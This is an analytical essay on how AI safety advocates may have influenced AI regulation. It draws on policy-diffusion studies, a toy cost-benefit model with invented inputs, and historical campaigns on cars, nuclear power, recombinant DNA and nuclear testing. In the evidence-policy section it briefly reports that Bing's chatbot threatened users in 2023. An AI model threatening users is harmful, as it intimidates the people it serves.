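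Incidents can coincide with laws as well. If an incident pushes every developer to improve equally, its effect cancels out in the subtraction. But if thieves steal a model from a covered firm in the month the law takes effect, that firm may tighten its security far more than the others do, and researchers will mistakenly attribute the extra improvement to the law.

### How laws spread between governments

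Comparing developers can show what a law did, but not whether the government would have passed it without advocates. Political scientists study many governments over many years to estimate that. In the standard approach, event-history analysis, researchers estimate how likely each government without a policy was to adopt it in a given year.

*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) introduced this approach to the study of how American states adopt new policies. Earlier researchers had mostly explained adoption either by a state's own characteristics or by the example of its neighbours. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry combined both explanations in one model and applied it to state lotteries, which began in New Hampshire in 1964. A state belongs to the "risk set" until it adopts a lottery. The hazard rate is the probability that a state in the risk set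 will adopt one in a given year.

Only about 3% of their 857 observations, each covering one state in one year, recorded a new lottery. For a typical state in an election year, the predicted chance of adoption was 1.3% if no neighbour had a lottery, 4.2% if two did and 23.4% if six did. In the year after an election, the chance with six such neighbours was only 6.5%. The model also included income, religion and the state's finances, so the neighbours' apparent influence was less likely to reflect mere similarity between adjoining states. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964* extended the analysis to 2007 and again found that fiscal, political and regional factors mattered.

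To estimate the influence of AI safety advocates, a researcher could add a measure of their activity in each state and year, then calculate how likely each state would have been to act if that activity had been zero. But advocates choose where to work. They will look more influential than they are if they choose states where politicians are already sympathetic, and they may look useless if they choose states where the need is greatest.

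A study of smoking laws shows how hard it can be to infer a group's influence from policy outcomes. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) examined the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. In some of its models, cities were more likely to restrict smoking if tobacco lobbyists made up a larger share of lobbyists in the state capital. The tobacco lobby presumably wasn't campaigning for restrictions, and Shipan and Volden cautiously suggested that health campaigners gave up on state governments where the industry was strong and turned to cities.

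Their main purpose was to separate four ways in which a policy can spread:

| Route | Why a government adopts the policy | Effect on a city's odds of restricting smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy appears to have worked elsewhere | 49% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of the state's population under a similar local law |
| Competition | It fears losing business to neighbours, or expects to gain by matching them | 14% lower with three equally large neighbours that had no such law |
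| Imitation | It wants to resemble a government it admires | About three times as high if the nearest bigger city had acted |
| Coercion | A higher government forces it or puts pressure on it | 26% lower after a state law, and 94% lower after a state law that barred local ones |

In smoking policy, coercion mostly stopped cities from acting, but a higher government can also push lower ones to adopt a policy, for example by threatening to withhold money. The effects in the table come from models that tested one route at a time. When Shipan and Volden tested all four together, the estimated effect of imitation fell by more than half, because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. They conceded that the routes are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, since a neighbour's restaurant ban offers a lesson and also changes where smokers go to eat. According to Gilardi (2016),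 later scholars broadly agree that policies spread through learning, competition and emulation. Gilardi also distinguishes diffusion from states becoming more alike for other reasons. For example, two states can pass similar AI laws without influencing each other, because both worry about the same chatbot.

How a policy spreads affects how much credit advocates deserve. If New York learned from a law that campaigners won in California, those campaigners deserve some credit for New York's law too, and New York's own campaigners may deserve less.

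### What American states can reveal

*The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, recommends using differences between American states to study the effects of AI policy. It notes that states learn from one another and compete for companies, and that state legislators often point to neighbouring states when arguing for a new policy. The states at least share a national government and economy, which makes them easier to compare than countries.

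But the states that regulate AI already differ from those that don't. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 AI bills. States with younger populations and Democratic-leaning voters introduced many, as did richer states with Democratic governors. States with Republican-leaning voters, or with older and poorer populations, introduced few. Comparing states with many bills to states with few would therefore also mean comparing different electorates.

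The same problem affects a finding about state AI committees, which study the subject and recommend policy. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that had set one up, and cites research showing that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. The committees may have led to those laws, but a legislature that cares enough about AI to create a committee might have passed them anyway.

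Another limit is the small number of frontier safety laws. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and 28 had laws on political ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present*. That is enough for an event-history study. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 67 new deepfake laws in 2025 but highlighted frontier safety laws in only two states, California and New York. Both states are populous and fit Denford and colleagues' descriptions of states that produce many AI bills. Two cases are too few for a statistical model to separate the effects of advocacy, wealth and politics.

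Federal pressure will complicate later comparisons. President Trump's December 2025 order directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatens to withhold infrastructure funds, as Denford and colleagues describe. Shipan and Volden would class this as attempted coercion. Their 94% figure does not apply here, because it came from state laws that had already barred local ones, while the order's legal force was still uncertain. Still, if fewer states pass AI safety laws after 2025, that would not by itself show that advocates had become less persuasive.

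Researchers can also look for copied text in bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if it contained close matches for at least ten of the template's sentences. Twelve bills were highly similar to a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine to one that the software company Workday had reportedly promoted, and four to one from the American Legislative Exchange Council. Such copying can come close to the smoking-gun evidence of process tracing, because it shows where the words came from. But a legislator who had already decided to regulate AI might have used a template merely to save time. This method would also miss influence that didn't involve copying.

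### China as a comparison

China is the closest example of a large country that regulated AI without the safety movement. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, when people who worried about human extinction from AI had little influence on Chinese policy.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists fifteen measures that would help governments learn about AI risks, and reviews which of them several countries had in place by February 2025. China had three in full (registration of models, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers) and six more in part. Britain and the United States had only one each, a government AI institute.

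China is a poor model of what Britain or the United States would have done without the movement. Its government can issue rules without winning over a divided legislature, and it had its own reasons to control what algorithms show people. These differences are a more plausible explanation for the contrast in regulation than the idea that safety advocates, who were far more active in Britain and the United States, prevented regulation there.

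China's example does count strongly against the claim that governments would have left AI alone if nobody had warned them about catastrophe. The deepfake laws in 46 American states are further evidence against it, since people can want protection from fake sexual images without worrying about extinction. Campaigners who take credit for governments regulating AI at all are therefore claiming too much.

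We can learn much less from it about rules on catastrophic risk. China's rules on generative AI led to tests of what models produce. These resembled the tests that safety advocates want, but they looked for different kinds of misbehaviour and did not focus on catastrophe. China also did not require developers to report their computing power, document how they would shut a model down or report serious incidents. The European Union fully required incident reporting and partly required the other two. This may be because such rules need a safety movement to push for them, or because the EU regulates most products more thoroughly.

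China wasn't completely cut off from the movement's ideas either. A white paper from a Chinese standards committee discussed self-improving algorithms as early as 2019. By the time of the 2023 rules, Western researchers had also popularised testing AI models for dangerous abilities. If their work influenced Chinese officials, that was another case of spillover, and the comparison would make the movement look less influential than it was. But testing a product before release is such an obvious precaution that officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

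### A simple model of the net effect

Even with a good estimate of what advocates achieved, we would need to subtract the harm they did. A small model with entirely invented inputs helps show which assumptions matter. It measures safety practice in point-years, where one point-year means developers score one point higher for one year.

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that advocacy was decisive in getting a policy adopted. If it was, the policy arrived two years earlier than it otherwise would have, and during those years it raised developers' scores by 20 points. The expected gain is:

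0.4 × 2 × 20 = 16 point-years

Now suppose that advocacy also added 0.25 to the probability of a political backlash, which would set safety policy back by three years and leave scores 25 points lower in that time. The expected loss is:

0.25 × 3 × 25 = 18.75 point-years

The net effect is −2.75 point-years, so on these numbers the advocacy did slightly more harm than good. But small changes in the estimated probabilities would reverse that result. The gain exceeds the loss if the added chance of a backlash is below 16 / 75, or about 0.21, or if that chance stays at 0.25 but the chance that advocacy was decisive rises above about 0.47. Few people could honestly claim to know either probability that precisely. If the added chance of a backlash could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the net effect ranges from a gain of 8.5 point-years to a loss of 14.

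Errors in the earlier comparisons also affect this result. Using the difference-in-differences estimate of 10 points instead of 20 gives a gain of 8 point-years, and using the corrected estimate of 18 gives 14.4.

The model also gives a point of safety practice the same value in every year, although good practice probably matters more once AI systems are more dangerous. If a backlash came late enough for each lost point to matter twice as much, the expected loss would be 37.5. The model treats the two probabilities as separate, but an aggressive campaign might be both more likely to win and more likely to provoke opponents. It also leaves out any harm a policy does while working as intended.

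More sophisticated models still depend on judgements like these. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried to compare policies before anyone adopts them. Members of the public had proposed 31 actions against AI-driven political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and a model trained to match public ratings estimated how much milder the harm had become. A search program then looked for combinations that did well on harm, cost and public support. It chose a few cheap, popular actions when all three counted equally, and many more actions when harm counted most. Barnett and colleagues point out that they measured perceived reductions in harm, which may differ from real ones.

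### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Since nobody can estimate these effects well, some people think governments should hold off on AI regulation until they know more. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that there is no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence against. Seventeen researchers wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

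Casper and colleagues replied that this can be self-defeating, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a run of successes can hide a danger until the first disaster, as happened with the space shuttle Challenger. Casper and colleagues added that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research to delay regulation, and criticised the seventeen researchers for not disclosing that five of them had ties to AI companies and other technology firms.

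Those ties are a reason to read the seventeen researchers' proposal carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The stronger part of the reply is the distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports would supply that evidence.

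The seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies. They too favoured a registry and incident reporting, though they did not say what regulators should do about either. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether governments should make such reporting compulsory now.

Casper and colleagues considered two objections to imposing the fifteen duties on their list. To the objection that the duties would burden developers, they answered that the largest companies had already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. To the objection that reporting rules would lead to stricter rules, they replied that this would happen only if the reported information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

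They did not consider the political cost, which decided the result in the net-effect model. Suppose a reporting rule raised safety practice by only 5 points, with the other inputs for the gain unchanged. The expected gain would be 0.4 × 2 × 5 = 4 point-years, and an added backlash chance of just over 5% would cancel it. The information from the reports could easily be worth more than that, but the calculation would have to include its value.

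Compulsory reporting would also leave part of the measurement problem unsolved. To estimate what the law changed, researchers would need comparable information about developers it doesn't cover, and about both groups from before anyone expected the law. They won't get this information from the reports if only covered developers have to file them, and only after the law takes effect.

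## What happened when campaigners shaped the regulation of earlier technologies?

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects, but researchers have had decades to study how governments and scientists restrained cars, nuclear power, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons tests. In each case, people who feared the technology pressed for limits and got at least part of what they wanted, though it is harder to say whether those limits made anyone safer.

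### Car safety in the United States

In 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the American car industry. According to The Detroit Bureau, most of the book concerns safety features that carmakers knew about but did not fit. General Motors had Nader investigated, and a Senate subcommittee summoned its executives to explain themselves. Greg Daugherty writes on History.com that the hearing humiliated the company and put Nader on every network's evening news. In August 1966 the House of Representatives passed a car safety bill by 371 votes to 0, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The act required federal safety standards for all new cars.

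Congress might well have passed some law without Nader. It had held hearings on car safety in 1956, some states already required seat belts, and the Johnson administration had its own bill. But according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the final law was much stricter than the administration's bill. The difference is a rough measure of what the campaign and the scandal achieved together. It may be too low, because the administration proposed its bill after Nader's book came out, and the book may have already influenced it. Some of the effect was also due to General Motors' blunder rather than the campaign.

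Carmakers would probably have moved slowly if left alone. In the mid-1950s Ford marketed safety, offering padded dashboards and optional belts for $27. Fewer than 2% of buyers chose the belts, Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and some in the industry concluded that safety did not sell.

#### Peltzman's objection

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety devices required by law had almost no effect on total road deaths, although engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without them. People who feel better protected take more risks, which economists call offsetting behaviour. If seat belts make a crash 20% less likely to kill, but drivers respond by having 25% more crashes, just as many people die (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Peltzman found signs that the law had saved some car occupants but caused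 more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Other researchers soon criticized his statistics. Robertson (1977) objected in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had combined deaths that should be counted separately, such as those of motorcyclists and car occupants. When they were separated, the same model showed that regulation had reduced deaths and had not harmed pedestrians. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reported that Peltzman's equations were too unstable to support predictions.

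Later estimates of the offset vary widely. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an offset large enough to matter, but its estimate was imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the field and wrote that most tests had found at least some offset.

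In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He maintained, however, that his critics dispute only the size of the response, not its existence.

#### How many lives the standards saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, has produced the most detailed estimates. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, used records of fatal crashes and the safety devices in each vehicle to estimate how many more people would have died without those devices. For example, if 1,000 drivers died in head-on crashes in cars of 1960 design, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121, leaving 879 deaths. Adding lap-and-shoulder belts would have reduced the deaths to 510, and adding air bags would have reduced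 them to 381. Kahane applied this calculation in reverse to real crashes and estimated that the devices saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

That total includes devices that carmakers fitted voluntarily. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate these from devices added because of federal rules. They assumed that, without a rule, the share of new cars with a device would have stayed where it was just before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30% of new cars had the device then and all of them had it two years later, they credited the rule with the other 70 percentage points. Their yearly figures add up to about 552,000 lives saved by the rules and 309,000 by voluntary fitting. NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credited the agency's standards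 with all 860,000.

Even 552,000 may be too high, because carmakers would surely have kept adding some devices to more cars without the rules. If 60% of cars would have had a device anyway, the rule added 40 percentage points, not 70. But some devices that Simons and colleagues counted as voluntary may have worked less well than the rules later required.

Other estimates are far larger because they credit more causes:

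| Source | Lives saved | Period | What the estimate credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | About 552,000 | 1968–2019 | Devices added because of federal rules |
| Kahane | 613,501 | 1960–2012 | All vehicle safety devices, required or not |
| NHTSA | More than 860,000 | 1968–2019 | All vehicle safety devices linked to a federal standard |
| Safety campaigners, in The Nation | 3.5 million | From 1966 | The whole fall in the death rate |
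| Study reported by Jensen | About 5.8 million | 1968–2015 | All traffic safety measures, including action against drunk driving |

The 5.8 million figure comes from a study reported in Jensen (2018), *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*. The campaigners' figure appears in The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's Unsafe at Any Speed*, and it assumes that the 1966 rate of 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles driven would have lasted for half a century. At that rate, 167,956 Americans would have died on the roads in 2014, compared with the 32,675 who did.

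But driving had been getting safer long before Nader. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall in the death rate at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. A steady 3% fall from 1966 would have brought the rate to about 1.3 by 2014, or about 39,000 deaths that year. This comparison is biased against the law because the 3% average includes four decades of regulation, but it shows how much the law's estimated effect depends on the choice of counterfactual.

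#### Do the estimates answer Peltzman?

NHTSA's method cannot detect offsetting behaviour, because it starts from crashes that happened. Suppose that 1,000 people would die in a year without belts. Belts halve the chance that a crash kills, but drivers become bolder and crash 50% more often, so 750 people die and belts save 250. An analyst who sees only the crash records would estimate that those crashes would have killed 1,500 people without belts, and conclude that belts saved 750. Maheshri and Winston criticise research that relies on police crash reports in general on these grounds.

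Kahane's figures offer some indirect evidence that bolder driving did not cancel the whole gain from safer vehicles. He split the fall in deaths per mile into two indices, one for safer vehicles and one for everything else, each starting at about 100 in 1960. Between 1983 and 2012 the vehicle index fell from 87 to 44, and the index for everything else fell from 51 to 43. If bolder driving had cancelled the whole gain, the extra crashes alone would have raised the second index to about 101. For it to end at 43, better roads, medicine and policing would have had to cut the risk by 57% in 29 years. That is possible, since this index had halved between 1960 and 1983, but Kahane attributes much of the earlier fall to changes that could hardly happen twice, such as the baby boomers growing out of their teens and the building of the Interstate highways.

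Peltzman also looked for the effect very early. In 1975 the vehicle index was still above 90, because many cars on the road had been built before the standards.

The standards probably saved fewer lives than NHTSA claims, but still a great many. Simons and colleagues value the benefits of the required devices at almost 19 times what the devices cost, so the standards would be worthwhile even if NHTSA had overstated their benefits tenfold.

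The law changed cars much faster than it changed drivers' behavior. For years millions of people did not wear their seat belts, until states made wearing them compulsory in the mid-1980s. Earlier, NHTSA's rules had led carmakers to build 1974 models that would not start until the people in front buckled up, which made drivers so angry that Congress banned the agency from requiring such a device. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* describes criticism, decades later, of the agency's handling of defective Takata air bags, the subject of the largest recall ever.

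### Nuclear power

American opponents of nuclear power worked through courts, licensing hearings and protest. In 1971 they won a court case over a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, and the ruling forced the federal regulator to examine reactors' environmental effects much more thoroughly. In 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on health, but it frightened the public. The regulator stopped issuing licences for a time and tightened its rules on control rooms, training and emergency planning.

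Orders for new reactors in the United States had mostly stopped years before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for ending their construction. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, borrowing became expensive, and the cost of building a reactor kept rising.

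#### The dispute over costs

Supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for most of the rise in costs. The rules changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and redo it. Delays also added interest. If a utility has spent $1 billion on a plant and then has to wait three years, interest at 10% a year adds $331 million, even with no further construction.

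Others point to the utilities, which started construction before they had finished the designs. Nearly every plant was different, so crews learned little from one that they could use on the next. Some of the new rules also responded to real failures. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the cables that controlled the reactors. The regulator would have had good reason to require better fire protection even without the anti-nuclear movement.

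Costs rose in France too, though much less. A single state-owned utility built reactors there to a few standard designs, and protesters had few ways to delay construction. The contrast suggests that American regulation and litigation added a good deal to costs, but France's standard designs could account for much of the difference. Nobody has convincingly separated these causes, and the movement would in any case be responsible for only part of whatever regulation added.

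The anti-nuclear movement's influence is clearest at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. After the Three Mile Island accident, local officials who opposed the plant refused to help plan for an evacuation. The utility finished the reactor anyway, at a cost of about $6 billion, but never ran it commercially.

Safety practices at working reactors improved after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Within a year, utilities had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, since they knew a disaster at one could close them all. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade. The accident explains these improvements better than the protests do, although public hostility gave utilities more to lose from another accident.

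#### Deaths from the power that replaced German reactors

Closing a nuclear reactor removes one danger, but if coal replaces the lost electricity, people face air pollution instead. This is risk substitution, where a measure reduces one risk and increases another. It differs from offsetting behaviour, in which people respond to protection by taking more of the same kind of risk.

Germany closed almost half of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and decided to close the rest by 2022. The accident alone cannot explain the decision, since France and Britain kept their reactors. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had helped to pass an earlier phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of Fukushima. Campaigners had therefore established the phase-out as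 a policy option before the accident gave a government that had opposed it a reason to adopt it.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the effects of the phase-out in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power plants, used it to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and compared those predictions with what happened. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

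Their working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). These figures imply a value of roughly $7.6 million or a little more per death. Even the largest estimates of what Germany gained from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste were far below $12 billion.

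The version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives a lower cost, between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, again mostly from pollution deaths. A lower cost could mean fewer deaths or a lower value for each, so the figure of 1,100 should be treated with some caution. They still concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly data and found that the closures had increased carbon emissions.

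Closing reactors while coal plants were still running meant that Germany burned more coal than necessary, because any new wind farm could have replaced coal instead. Many German campaigners wanted wind and solar power to replace the reactors, and they could fairly say that nobody made the government keep burning coal. The harm should shrink as Germany closes its coal plants. The estimate does not apply to the United States, where opponents mostly stopped new reactors from being built. Estimating deaths there would require guessing what utilities would have built and when.

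### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease. After a conference in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote a public letter about the danger. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, then led a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee called for a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a federal committee to draft guidelines, and an international meeting, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an article on Encyclopedia.com.

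*Science* published the committee's letter in July 1974. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

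The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued its guidelines in 1976. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. Scientists took the rules seriously but did not always follow them. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat gene for insulin using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one.

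The guidelines bound only researchers who worked with federal money, but companies generally said they would follow them too, partly to avoid stricter regulation. Congress was considering several bills to regulate the research, though none passed, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of it at Harvard for months. The guidelines did not fit industry especially well. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that scientists at Asilomar had academic research in mind, and that standards for biotechnology products came later.

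NIH had made little provision for revising the guidelines, and the first revisions were slow. But NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly in the early 1980s, once years of experiments had produced none of the feared diseases. Other industrialised countries did much the same around that time.

Without Berg's committee, NIH would probably have written some rules eventually, but scientists would have continued the disputed experiments in the meantime. Since the experiments turned out to be safe, the moratorium and the guidelines probably prevented little harm, and they delayed the research by perhaps two or three years at most. They were still reasonable, because nobody knew in 1974 that the experiments were safe, and a short delay was a small sacrifice for finding out. The scientists may also have benefited politically, since their own rules made it easier to argue that Congress didn't need to act.

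Critics object that the scientists chose which questions to discuss as well as how to answer them. The organisers of Asilomar concentrated on laboratory accidents and kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy by themselves. The organisers had a practical defence, since 150 people were unlikely to agree on all of this in four days. But the omission mattered, because the Soviet Union was then secretly building up a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and guidelines for careful laboratories could do nothing to stop it.

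*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the first NIH guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. But the guidelines had unusual advantages. NIH could withdraw funding from scientists who disobeyed, and few companies yet had money at stake. Recombinant DNA technology was also only a few years old, as Katja Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar.

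### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and wind carried the fallout around the world. Castle Bravo, an American test in the Pacific in 1954, caused what the Nuclear Museum calls the worst radiological disaster in American history. The chemist Linus Pauling led a campaign against testing, and thousands of scientists signed his petition, as EBSCO's *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing* recounts. Alarm grew in 1959, when radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

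There is good evidence that public opinion on nuclear testing had worried American leaders for years. President Eisenhower told his weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", and his secretary of state warned him that the political damage from more tests would outweigh the military gain. Both remarks appear in PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. PeaceVoice favours disarmament, but Eisenhower had no obvious reason to flatter campaigners when speaking to weapons scientists. In 1958 the American, British and Soviet governments stopped testing while they negotiated.

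That pressure was not enough to produce a treaty. Testing resumed in 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers, by then including France, carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Hamblin, 2013) says that negotiators became serious only after this crisis. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept some inspections to verify a ban.

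The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the 1963 test ban better than the campaign against testing does, but it explains less well why the governments chose to limit tests. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, as one would expect from leaders who had nearly gone to war by misunderstanding. A test ban was available as a further step because campaigners had spent years building public demand for one and diplomats had spent years negotiating one. The crisis might have led only to agreements like the hotline if there had been no campaign, and the test ban talks might have dragged on without the crisis.

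The treaty left underground testing legal. This is consistent with governments responding to fear of fallout, since underground tests release much less of it. But the exemption also let both sides avoid a dispute over inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year at most, and the Americans wanted more. Because either motive could explain the exemption, it is weak evidence of the campaign's influence by the standards for causal evidence described earlier.

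The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did not slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped both countries develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

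The 1963 nuclear test ban may have weakened the movement that had demanded it. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer described how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons afterwards. The ban satisfied people who had mainly feared radioactive fallout in milk, so campaigners who had hoped it would lead to disarmament lost their most persuasive argument.

### What the cases share, and why they give no success rate

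Three of these campaigns made their largest gains after events the campaigners did not control: the General Motors scandal, a reactor accident and the missile crisis. The campaigners had prepared demands that politicians could take up quickly. The DNA scientists needed no such event, but they were asking colleagues to restrain themselves, and a funder was ready to enforce the result.

The measures also tended to change their immediate target while leaving people free to adapt around it. Carmakers fitted belts that drivers did not wear. Germany closed reactors and burned coal instead. Biologists contained their bacteria while weapons programmes continued elsewhere, and governments moved their nuclear tests underground. Moving the tests cancelled little of the benefit of reduced fallout, but the harm from burning coal probably outweighed the benefit of closing the reactors. To predict such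 outcomes, campaigners would have had to consider how drivers, utilities or generals would respond.

These four cases are well known partly because the campaigners won some of what they wanted, so the success rate among them is not a reliable guide to how well AI safety advocates will do. Suppose that out of 200 campaigns against dangerous technologies, 20 succeeded, and historians wrote at length about 12 of the successes and 3 of the failures. Anyone who learned from those histories would see a success rate of 12 in 15, or 80%, when the true rate was 10%.

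Choosing cases at random would remove that bias, but four would still be far too few. If three out of four random campaigns had succeeded, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as success. The test ban was a success for people who feared fallout and a disappointment for those who wanted disarmament, and many people belonged to both groups. To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to list campaigns before knowing how they ended, including those that every government ignored.

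## Did safety advocates bring about the AI policies of 2023 to 2026?

AI safety advocates wanted something like the Bletchley summit, President Biden's executive order, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's frontier AI law, and governments produced all of these between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that advocates contributed to a policy is strong if the policy would be hard to explain without them, for example because an advocate wrote part of the text. It is moderate if they asked early, had access to the decision-makers and got something close to what they wanted, but others were also pushing for it. It is weak if little besides timing or shared opinions connects them to the result.

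Why a government decided to act and why it chose a particular policy are often separate questions. ChatGPT's release gave every government a reason to act on AI, but it didn't determine whether they would focus on jobs, copyright, deepfakes or biological weapons.

### Britain: the summit, the institute and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. The same month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In April ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to spend on the technology behind chatbots.

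Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, and they issued a joint statement (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*). This was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged that superintelligent AI might be an existential threat, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. In June he announced the summit, which took place at Bletchley in November. There his government launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024.

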